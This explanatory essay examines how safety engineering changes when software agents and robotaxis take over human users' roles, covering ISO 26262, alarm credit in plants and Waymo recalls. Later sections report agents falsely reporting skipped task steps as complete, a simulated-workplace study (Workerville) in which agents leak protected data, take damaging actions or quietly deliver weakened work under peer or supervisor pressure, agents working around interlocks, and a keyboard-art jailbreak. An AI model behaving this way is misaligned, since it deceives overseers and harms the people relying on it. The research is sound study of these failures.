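# When software agents replace human users: what changes for safety engineering

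## What does it mean for a software agent to take a user's place?

Safety engineering is the practice of working out in advance how a system could injure people or destroy things they value, and designing it so that it doesn't. The field developed around aircraft, railways, chemical plants and cars. These had people at the controls, and safety methods came to rely on those people to read the gauges, notice when something was wrong, and stop.

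Companies now give some of those positions to software agents. An agent here is software that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and carrying them out through tools or machinery. Most recent agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Verbs such as "choose" are shorthand for a computation and don't imply that the software has intentions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, includes the same caveat.

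### One booking, done twice

A diner booking a table on a restaurant's website sees that eight o'clock is gone, decides that half past seven will do, and submits the form. If the restaurant then asks for a deposit that nobody had mentioned, she may well close the tab, though she probably wouldn't count that as a step in the task.

Now suppose she asks an agent for a table for four on Friday, around eight. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agents that browse the web, describes how such an agent works. The agent receives text derived from the page's underlying structure, an image of the rendered page, or both. In the text version, every button and field has an identifier. The model outputs an identifier and an action, such as a click on element 1582, and the code around the model (the harness) performs the click. When the model works from an image, it outputs screen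 coordinates instead.

A software agent that takes a user's place takes over perceiving, choosing, acting and stopping. Stopping includes recognizing both when the job is finished and when it should go no further. In a plant, for example, an operator who raises a reactor's temperature setting reads the trend display, picks a value, types it in, and puts it back if the pressure climbs. An agent with tools for reading sensors and writing settings can do all of that. But the operator may also hear that a pump sounds wrong, and the agent has no access to that sound unless someone thought to install a microphone.

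The four don't have to pass to the agent together, and products differ most in how they divide stopping between the user and the agent. Staufer and colleagues, whose data run to the end of 2025, found that ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval at sensitive points such as a checkout. Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds on its own after the initial request, and the user cannot easily step in until it finishes. Agents also sometimes stop themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its own usage data, found that the coding agent Claude Code paused to ask for clarification on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its pauses and sought approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic adds that the pauses may not come at the right moments.

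### The agent loop

The agent makes the booking by repeating a short cycle. The harness gives the model the goal, a list of available tools, and a record of the steps so far. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular function with given inputs. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the record, which the model uses to produce the next step. In the booking, the first call might fetch Friday's free tables. If the result shows nothing at eight, the second call might select half past seven. The cycle ends when the model's output marks the task as done, when it reaches a preset limit, or when a person stops it.

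A fixed program could book the table too. Its programmer would write the sequence beforehand: open the page, select eight o'clock, submit, and report an error if the slot has gone. Every branch exists before the program runs, so a tester can at least list them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places systems on a scale between this and full autonomy, according to who controls the flow of the program. At the bottom, the program prints or stores the model's output. Higher up, the output selects one of two paths that a programmer wrote, and above that it selects a tool and the tool's inputs. In a multi-step agent, the model also controls whether the loop repeats. People still determine which functions exist, but the system determines which of them to run, when and how. At the top, the system writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues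 argue that nobody should build systems at this last level.

The multi-step agent is the difficult case for a safety engineer because nobody can list its possible paths in advance, though an engineer can list its tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, calls the set of actions that the tools permit the agent's action space, and separates tools that read or analyse data from tools that change something outside the agent. Stein treats autonomy separately, as a matter of configuration. A deployer can set the same coding agent to ask for approval at each step or to run through many steps from one prompt. For safety purposes, an agent with wide permissions is a different system when a person approves every action than when it runs alone.

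Much of what companies sell as agents is closer to a fixed program than the word suggests. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 deployments in detail and found that 16 followed a workflow that people had set in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom in how it carries out each stage, but it can't change their order.

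### Losses, hazards and risk

A loss is an outcome that those concerned want to prevent. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides, lists injury, death, property damage, pollution and mission failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), defines a hazard as a state of the system that, in unfavourable surroundings, leads to a loss. Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. An analyst using STPA first names the losses and hazards, then maps who or what controls the system, and then asks how each control action (a command to the system) could lead to one of those hazards.

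In the plant, a reactor above its rated pressure is a hazard and an injured worker is a loss. Whether the hazard leads to the loss depends partly on who is nearby. In the booking, the hazard might be an agent with access to a saved payment card and a wrong record of what the diner agreed to spend.

An Eclipse glossary quotes the handbook's advice that a list of losses should not mention individual components or specific causes. Replacing the operator with an agent therefore leaves the list largely unchanged, since a burst reactor is the same loss whoever entered the setting. Many of the hazards also stay the same, but the replacement changes how the system gets into a hazardous state and who or what can get it out.

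### Who is who

When one person did the whole task, a single word, "user", covered several jobs. With an agent in the middle, those jobs come apart.

| Role | Meaning | In the booking | In the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A person who operates a system directly, for their own purposes or as their job | The diner, before the agent | The control-room operator, before the agent |
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The diner | The company that runs the plant |
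| Supervisor | A person who watches the agent's work and can intervene, but does not perform the task | The diner, if she watches | An operator, if the company keeps one on shift |
| Developer | The organisation that builds the agent or its model | An AI company | An AI company, perhaps with an automation supplier |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it tools, data and permissions | The firm that offers the booking assistant | The company that runs the plant |
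| Outsider | A person or organisation that the agent affects without their having agreed to deal with it | The restaurant | People who live downwind |

"Participant" covers anyone, agents included, whose own choices affect what the system does. The technology doesn't require a supervisor, so that role can be empty. Staufer and colleagues rate the person's involvement on a scale that runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They place Comet at the last two levels.

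It can be hard to separate an agent's developer from its deployer. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets its customers assemble agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product, since the platform cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the underlying model. Outsiders may not know they are dealing with software. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index, the researchers found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and six present themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Perplexity has argued that its assistants "work just like a human assistant". Amazon disagreed and threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

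### Three kinds of replacement

The booking agent uses software made for people. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on telling browsing agents apart from human visitors, tested several commercial products of this sort, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Comet and Manus. The screen survives the change of user. So do the greyed-out button, the red warning and the box that asks "are you sure?", all of which a designer put there for a human reader. To the agent they are more text or more pixels, and whether they still restrain anything is an empirical question. (Some firms now build separate interfaces for agents, which drop the human screen altogether.)

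Other agents operate a physical machine. Robotaxis are the familiar case, and Mitchell and colleagues also point to industrial and medical robots, some of which now incorporate language models. Stein's collection of agent tools includes ones that steer drones. One of the riskier groups of actions in Anthropic's data was moving containers of metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though Anthropic could not tell which of the actions it recorded were real and which were simulated. Unlike actions in office software, many of a machine's actions cannot be undone, and a vehicle at speed cannot wait for somebody to answer a question.

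An agent can also hold a post in an organisation. A new email or a changed database record starts its work, without a person assigning the task. Staufer and colleagues found six business platforms whose agents work like this, with no person involved while the task runs. Such an agent may not work through a screen or a machine whose safeguards it could inherit. It takes over a job, which includes much that the job description leaves out, such as whom to warn when a figure looks odd, or which instruction from a manager to query. An agent that runs a reactor on the night shift through an operator's screen might fit all three descriptions.

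### How far the shift has gone

The most careful deployment study found that the primary users of agents are mostly people, which seems at first to show that little has changed. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025 and first released their paper that December. Besides the 20 case studies, they ran a 47-question online survey. It drew 306 valid responses, and they kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 67 respondents who identified their system's primary users, 92.5% named people (52% named company employees and 40% outside customers). About 8% named other software.

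An agent can serve a person and also replace her as a user, so this result doesn't mean that agents have replaced almost nobody. The question was about who receives the agent's work, while replacement is about who operates the system that the agent works on. A clinician whose insurance approvals are prepared by an agent is one of the people served, but the agent has also taken over part of a procedure that she used to carry out herself. Among the practitioners, 72% gave fewer hours of human work as a reason for building their agent.

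The agents in the study mostly work under close human supervision. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. In one case study, the agent recommends fixes and engineers carry them out. However, the researchers found respondents largely through Berkeley events and their own networks, and Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates of how common these practices are.

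Very few of the web requests made by bots come from an agent that has taken a user's place, so counting them would exaggerate how often agents replace users. Fortune (2026) reported that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests, as counted by Cloudflare, a large internet-infrastructure company. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that the "agents" in Cloudflare's account are mostly systems that search the web because a person has asked a chatbot a question, and one question can lead to visits to hundreds of sites. Much of the remaining bot traffic collects content. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose the company could identify were for AI training.

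In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the company cannot see reviews that its customers carry out later, so the true level of oversight could be higher. Stein, who counted downloads of public agent tools, found that tools for changing things rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. The trend is clear, although a download does not prove that an agent ever called the tool.

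Some of these figures are already becoming outdated. At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code asked a person to approve each action by default, and experienced users switched to full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions. According to the blog post *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most of its paid plans would send approval decisions to an automatic classifier by default.

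Company surveys from 2026 give different results, partly because they measure different things: what AI is permitted to do, how people work with it in practice, and the scale of its use. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers say their AI can act on its own. In a survey by the software vendor Dynatrace, cited in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), people verify 69% of agents' decisions. In a Deloitte survey of 501 US business leaders, summarised in News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026), 15% had coordinated groups of agents running at scale and 42% were still testing small numbers of agents.

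Some firms may be growing less willing to let agents act without human review. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, describes two VentureBeat surveys of firms that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, though part of that drop may reflect who answered each survey. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, an article for safety engineers, observe that AI systems often leave the human operator in place but change the work around that person.

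## What did safety engineering rely on human users to do?

Engineers who design cars or chemical plants leave several jobs to the human users. They count on a driver to brake or steer when something goes wrong, to stay off the road in an ice storm, and to obey traffic law. They count on a plant operator to answer alarms. They also count on both to give up when refused. For example, a row of plastic cones closes a lane only because drivers accept that the lane is closed. Few of these jobs appear in any specification, but the car and process industries quantified two of them.

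### The driver in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, meaning protection from harm caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazardous event (a hazard combined with a driving situation) for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs up to S3, for the worst injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) defines controllability as the ability of an average driver, with standard training and in a suitable condition, to avoid the harm.

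Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the design requirements are, from A (mildest) to D. The engineer can find the level by adding the class numbers. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a fault makes the steering pull to one side at motorway speed. A crash could kill people (S3), and cars spend a lot of time at that speed (E4). The level then depends entirely on the driver:

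| Can a driver correct the pull? | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|
| C1: nearly always | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C2: usually | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| C3: rarely or never | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

Now take the driver away. The fault is no more frequent, the crash is no worse, and nobody has touched the steering. But nobody can correct the pull either, so the engineer enters C3, and steering that was good enough at level B has to meet level D. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, controllability generally rises to C3 from automation level 3 upward. (The industry's scale runs from 0 to 5, and level 3 is the first at which the driver may stop watching the road.)

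The change affects much more than steering. Severity and exposure can combine in 12 ways, excluding the zero classes. Three of these combinations carry an integrity level at C1, and nine do at C3. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives brake-light outages as an example of ASIL B and the loss of both rear lights as one of ASIL A, and predicts that some systems will move to higher levels as drivers become less available to help. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that a carmaker adding self-driving to an existing model therefore has to re-analyse the old parts, because those parts must now meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. The driving system also needs enough redundancy that no single fault can prevent the car from reaching a safe state.

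Rating every hazardous event C3 is crude, because the controllability classes describe a driver's chances of avoiding harm and a robotaxi has no driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two supplementary measures in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*. Transferability is the car's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. Predictability is how well pedestrians and other drivers can anticipate what the car will do in time to respond.

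Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a redundant system takes over without interruption) to T3 (no workable fallback). Engineers compare the class the developer claims with the class that tests support in a particular setting. A developer might claim T1 because the car can pull onto the shoulder, but on a road with a blocked shoulder, the tests might support only T2, a stop in the lane. If the gap is one class, Shinde and colleagues would have the developer qualify the claim, test further, or keep the car off such roads. A larger gap invalidates the claim in that setting unless the developer changes the design or the operating conditions.

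The comparison looks useful, though the classes don't yet have agreed pass marks, and three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. A success rate can also hide a fallback's dependence on the system it backs up. The driver's eyes and hands didn't depend on the car's software, but a fallback may share sensors, power or maps with the system that has just failed. The fault that makes the fallback necessary can then also disable it.

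### What an answered alarm is worth

Engineers at chemical plants express a similar dependence as a probability. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an engineer estimates how often something will start to go wrong, then what share of those events each protective layer will stop. An operator who responds to an alarm can be one of the layers. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator fails to take the right action when needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the engineer may be able to claim 0.01.

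If a reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, and the safety analysis assumes the operator fails to respond one time in ten, the failure goes uncorrected about once in a hundred years. If nobody answers the alarm, it goes uncorrected once in ten years, and another layer of protection has to provide the missing tenfold reduction.

Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, credits a protection layer only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem, can stop the problem, is kept in practice, and is proven to achieve the claimed probability. For safety alarms, HSE passes on industry guidance that the operator should have a written response that is simple, obvious and invariant, and that someone should verify the claimed workload and performance. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates how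 long the operator needs to decide and act, assesses the conditions that affect performance, and shows whether a credit of 0.1 is viable.

Even for people, the figure is less certain than it looks. Process Improvement Institute notes that some companies give operator response no credit at all, partly because human error is hard to measure at a given site. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants that claim the credit do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. Process Improvement Institute (2026) recommends testing how often operators succeed and giving them periodic refresher training.

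The 0.1 figure is an assumption about trained people, so it doesn't carry over to an agent that answers the alarm. The agent would have to qualify for its own figure, and software can meet some of the conditions more easily than others. Speed should rarely be a problem. Testing could be more thorough, since an agent can go through thousands of simulated alarms, which a night crew can't do. But the results apply only to the version of the model that was tested, and the developer may replace it next month.

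Independence is harder for an agent to establish. An agent that also runs the reactor may have caused the upset, and if it has misread the temperature, it may well misread the alarm. An operator gets no credit for catching their own mistake either, but a colleague might catch it, whereas a second copy of the same model could repeat the misreading. The response must also be simple and invariant, but if it is simple enough to write on a card, a conventional automatic trip can carry it out without a language model. A plant would want an agent for situations too complicated for a card, where credit was already hardest to justify. No credit is defensible until someone has tested the particular agent in the particular plant.

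Plants also have interlocks, which block commands that could start a hazard. HSE describes them as self-resetting by nature, so a command that fails now may succeed later. An operator whose command fails will usually want to know why, but an agent may treat the refusal as another failed step and retry, or look for a different valve with the same effect. Interlocks block only the commands their designers anticipated, so the designers relied on operators to recognize a blocked command as a warning and not cause the same hazard another way.

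### Koopman and Widen's redefinition of safety

Controllability and alarm credit explicitly involve a user. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman (Carnegie Mellon University) and Widen (University of Miami's law school) argue that the definition of safety also depends on one implicitly.

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It counts only injury to people as harm, and a hazard must come from malfunctioning behaviour, such as a failure or a departure from the design intent. A car that does exactly what its designers intended therefore counts as safe, even if they intended the wrong thing.

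ISO 21448 partly addresses this problem. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards caused by an incomplete specification or by the limits of the technology, such as a sensor's short range. It also includes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is designed to work. But it relies on developers being able to find enough of the dangerous situations before release.

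UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses and considers the vehicle's total risk. It leaves the definition of "safe" largely to the safety case, the developer's structured argument. That argument covers only a given application in a given environment.

Koopman and Widen identify four gaps that a human driver used to fill. One is that roads are an open world, which may produce too many kinds of rare event for any test programme to find them all. A human driver improvises when one happens. One robotaxi following a long articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into the back of the bus. Another hit a pedestrian whom a different car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath.

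A driver also enforces the limits of the ODD. Pilots are supposed to stay out of extreme weather, so an aircraft's designers can declare such weather out of scope. An autonomous vehicle has to recognise for itself when it is outside its ODD, and machine learning is poorly suited to this. If few people in the training data wore yellow, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The vehicle also has to respond reasonably when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. The problem extends to driver-assistance systems, even though a human is still present. US regulators linked one such system to at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, 15 injuries and a death. The common theme was that nothing enforced the ODD or made the driver pay enough attention.

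The third gap concerns everyone else on the road. A human driver who sees a large fire a few blocks ahead can take another route. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. None of the incidents was definitively shown to have injured anyone. Often the car had stopped because it couldn't handle the situation, which lowered its own risk of a crash but left it in the way of a fire crew. Of the 74 incidents, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with one of the country's heaviest emergency workloads. In another case, a concert overloaded the phone network and stranded a group of robotaxis on a street unrelated to the event.

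The last gap is legal and ethical. One manufacturer recalled a driving system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Even if a study showed that this prevented rear-end collisions, the system would still be breaking the law by design. Many people would also refuse to call automation safe if it halved total road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed.

Their proposed definitions replace the minimising of risk with the meeting of constraints:

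| Term | In the existing standards | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to people; UL 4600 adds animals, property and the environment | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and costs to society |
| Risk | Probability combined with severity | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to those affected |
| Safety constraint | Not among the core terms | A limit that stakeholders place on risk or on another aspect of the system |
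| Acceptable | Meets the overall risk level that the safety case sets (UL 4600) | Meets all the safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
| Safety case | Argues that the system is safe for a given application in a given environment | Argues that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints, with no limit to a given environment |

They also define safety engineering as work that continues through the system's whole life, including feedback from the field. A robotaxi blocking an ambulance now counts as a loss even if the patient recovers. If the safety case no longer assumes a "given environment", the developer must show what keeps the vehicle within its limits. If there is still a human operator, the developer may assign them the job of keeping it within those limits.

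Such a list of constraints may have no end, and stakeholders may not agree on it. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion and accept that a design team can't analyse every hazard in a city's traffic. They prefer rules for behaviour, such as leaving the travel lane when a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates. Such rules can conflict, as two did in 2025.

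### Robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. The cars also had to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how these requirements conflicted. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, some cars stopped for a school bus, then computed that they were in its way and drove past it. The release affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 citations but no collisions.

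A driver knows without being told which of those rules comes first. Koopman and Widen's approach would have required both rules and an order of priority between them. Waymo's remedy, installed by 17 November 2025, supplied that order, but it may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA announced a review of the remedy on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

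An operational design domain (ODD) failure followed in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Its perception worked, but it failed to stay out of the water, a decision engineers had always left to drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the cars' approved scope of operation with weather-related controls and map changes. Until a final remedy is ready, the company is keeping the cars away from such roads at risky times.

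On a single day in April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each episode and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

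Self-driving cars also continued to interfere with emergency crews, the subject of the San Francisco reports. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance during a deadly shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car away. The local ambulance chief said that crews had arrived within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient. In a July letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of such interference and called it a functional insufficiency, the term used in ISO 21448. The agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "edge cases". A US regulator was now treating a car that gets in the way as a safety problem even when it hits nobody, which is close to what Koopman and Widen had asked for.

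The formal rules have changed less. Shinde and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still worked from the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists proposed updates to federal standards for gear shifting, windscreen wiping and brakes, and planned revisions to those for mirrors and sun visors. The agency has only begun to develop standards for how well an automated vehicle must drive. It is therefore further along in removing equipment rules written around a driver than in specifying what the driver did.

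California has given some of the driver's duties to people outside the car. Rules in effect since July 2026 require companies to have a remote human operator answer an emergency line within 30 seconds and to direct their fleet out of an area within two minutes of an official message (The Legal 500, *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, 2026). From July 2028, companies must also send technicians who can move a stranded car by hand.

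### Was the user the weak link?

This account may be too generous to users. An operator who fails one time in ten is not a reliable component. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and Waymo's safety board considered how often they do when it decided on the bus recall. NHTSA's letter mentions that drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail, which suggests that some drivers do impede them. Koopman and Widen accept that people make every type of mistake on their list. Waymo claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to a company statement in The Robot Report.

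But a layer of protection that fails one time in ten still stops nine events out of ten. A user improves safety overall if they stop more trouble than they start, and the plant figures allow a rough calculation. If the operator causes 30 of 100 upsets and catches nine in ten of the 70 equipment faults, 7 of those faults get through. LOPA gives operators no credit for catching their own mistakes, so the other 30 upsets also get through, for a total of 37. With no operator and nobody answering alarms, all 70 equipment faults get through. If the operator had caused 60 of the 100 upsets, the totals would be 64 with the operator and 40 without. The two totals are equal when the operator causes about 47 of the 100.

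So the weak-link argument can be right, and it probably is in a plant where operators cause most of the upsets. But the calculation favors the argument by assuming that whatever replaces the operator causes no upsets of its own.

On the roads, a lower crash rate is good evidence that automation removes hazards that drivers create. It is weaker evidence that automation performs the duties that drivers performed, because a blocked ambulance or a car in a closed lane usually doesn't appear in crash statistics. Automation can also spread a mistake across many cars. A driver who misjudges a school bus affects one car, while Waymo's August release put the same error into the whole driverless fleet. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA (2025) opened its school-bus investigation, and the agency judged from a single incident that there had very likely been others.

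## How do agents fail differently from people?

An agent could make no more mistakes than the operator it replaced and still leave a plant less safe, because safeguards work against particular kinds of mistake. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Rotation would do little for a software dealer if the relief dealer were another copy of the same program. To tell which old safeguards still work, an engineer has to know which human errors agents share.

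### The "dirty dozen"

Trainers in aviation maintenance use a list of twelve common causes of human error, called the "dirty dozen". Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) propose a counterpart in agents for each cause in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, a short position paper that doesn't test the pairings.

| Cause of human error | Proposed counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|
| Lack of communication | The agent lacks information about the system, or its output is incomplete, wrong or hard to interpret |
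| Lack of teamwork | The agent doesn't fit properly with the other agents in the system |
| Lack of assertiveness | Its output isn't relevant enough for whatever uses it next |
| Complacency | It relies on its training when new information calls for an update |
| Fatigue | A decision needs more context than it can process |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than it can respond |
| Lack of knowledge | It has no access to the right reference material, or the model's own information is old |
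| Lack of resources | It has no access to the right software interface |
| Lack of awareness | It misses recent developments because its training data stop at a certain date |
| Distraction | Something in its input leads it to neglect its policies |
| Pressure | It puts speed ahead of accuracy |
| Norms | Norms implicit in the model conflict with the policies it should follow |

Some of these pairs share a remedy as well as a symptom, while others share little except the word.

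Agents and people are most alike in how they fail from lack of communication. An operator who starts a shift without being told that a valve is stuck can make the same bad decision as an agent whose record omits the valve. A handover in a fixed format helps both. The similarity weakens once information is missing, because an operator can often notice the gap and phone a colleague, while an agent may invent the missing information. Bellay and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that makes up a patient's symptoms and then recommends a dangerous treatment.

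An agent on a long task can skip steps as a tired operator does, but for a different reason. A model can take in only a finite amount of text at once, called its context window. As a long task fills the window, the agent may stop following an instruction it received at the start, including a safety instruction. A person tires from hours awake, whereas an agent's lapses come from the volume of text, so one enormous log file could cause them in the first minute. Limiting shift length is therefore the wrong safeguard for an agent. Starting a new session clears the window immediately, but it also discards whatever the old session had recorded about the job. Bellay and colleagues suggest giving data-heavy subtasks to separate agents that report back to a coordinator, which keeps the coordinator's own record short.

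Human complacency and its proposed counterpart in agents have little in common besides the name. People become complacent after a long run of uneventful shifts. In the agent version, an agent names a basketball player's former team even though it was given more recent information. The agent could make this error the first time it is used, so rotating staff or holding surprise drills wouldn't help. A better remedy is to check whether the answer agrees with the information supplied.

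Bellay and colleagues use "pressure" in their table to mean putting speed first, but in their text they compare it to an agent that performs only the first and last steps of a five-step task and reports all five as complete, as a person who feels obliged to report success might. An agent has no manager to fear, so the comparison doesn't explain why it misreports. Agents might still behave like people under pressure if urgent messages make them cut corners too, and researchers have since tested whether they do.

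### Workerville

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated workplace to test whether the conditions that lead employees to misbehave have the same effect on agents. Its 210 tasks cover areas such as finance, scheduling, health support and device control. In each task, a worker agent could disclose protected information, carry out a damaging operation or quietly deliver weakened work. A run counted as unsafe if the agent did any of these.

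The researchers varied three influences on the worker: the simulated user who supervised it, the other agents that sent it messages, and its long-term memory. Each could be protective, neutral or harmful. For instance, harmful peers presented shortcuts as normal, and a harmful memory contained resentful notes or precedents for acting first and checking later. They ran every task under 16 combinations of these influences on six models, for a total of 20,160 runs. Only the worker had tools, so any damage came from its own actions.

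With everything neutral, 26.7% of runs were unsafe. The influences moved that share a long way:

| Change in conditions | Change in unsafe runs (percentage points) | Models that moved in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor from protective to harmful | +42.7 | 6 of 6 |
| Peers from protective to harmful | +39.8 | 6 of 6 |
| Memory from protective to harmful | +33.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Protective peers added under a harmful supervisor | −5.8 | 3 of 6 |
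| Protective supervisor and peers added to a harmful memory | +14.5 | 6 of 6 |

The first three rows resemble ordinary office life, but the supervisor result is less informative than its size suggests. The harmful supervisor pressed for speed, but also asked the worker to act before approval, disclose restricted material or carry out high-risk operations. Much of the 42.7-point rise could therefore be obedience to the supervisor's orders. A cleaner test would have the supervisor demand speed without asking for anything forbidden. The peer result is somewhat stronger evidence of social influence, since an agent has less reason to treat a colleague's suggestion as an order.

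The last row has no obvious human parallel. Decent supervision and careful colleagues made things worse in every model, though they ought to help an employee who bears a grudge. The effects of the harmful influences also didn't simply add up. Unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% of runs with no harmful influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third harmful cue may be redundant or conflict with the others, but they didn't test this.

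The models also differed widely. With a harmful supervisor instead of neutral conditions, GPT-5.2's unsafe share rose from 30.0% to 74.8%, while the share for Tencent's HY-3 rose only from 12.9% to 21.4%. Each combination of model, task and conditions ran once, so small differences may be chance. The AI judge that scored the runs was right on 95% to 98% of test records labelled by people, which is easily accurate enough for effects of this size.

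In May 2025, Bellay and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of these models doesn't go beyond "correlational", and that agents don't natively consider whether their actions would break a safety policy. The experiment shows that this is too strong as a blanket statement about the models of 2026. Under neutral conditions, with nobody urging caution, the agents committed no unsafe act in about 73% of runs. In one pair of runs, the same model did the same task with different peers, and although it could apply the policy, whether it did so depended on those peers. It refused to fill in an approval after the fact and withheld the confidential packet when its peers were protective, but sent protected material out at every step when they were harmful.

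Better reasoning may not fix this. Luo and colleagues turned off "thinking" mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest unsafe share under neutral conditions (33.8%). This is weak evidence because it comes from one model that differs from the others in many other ways, and the test didn't include newer models such as GPT-5.6.

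### Failures with no close human counterpart

Engineers like systems in which a small change of input produces a small change of output. If a brake works at 50 and at 60 degrees, they can usually assume that it works at 55. Bellay and colleagues point out that large language models don't have this property, because their training makes them sensitive to context. Rewording a request can change how a model interprets all of it. Schneier and Sanders mention researchers who got answers to dangerous questions by writing them in letters drawn with keyboard symbols. A chemist who refuses to explain how to build a bomb won't change their mind because the question is written that way. Developers may since have fixed that weakness, but the swings in Workerville are evidence that surrounding text still had large effects in 2026.

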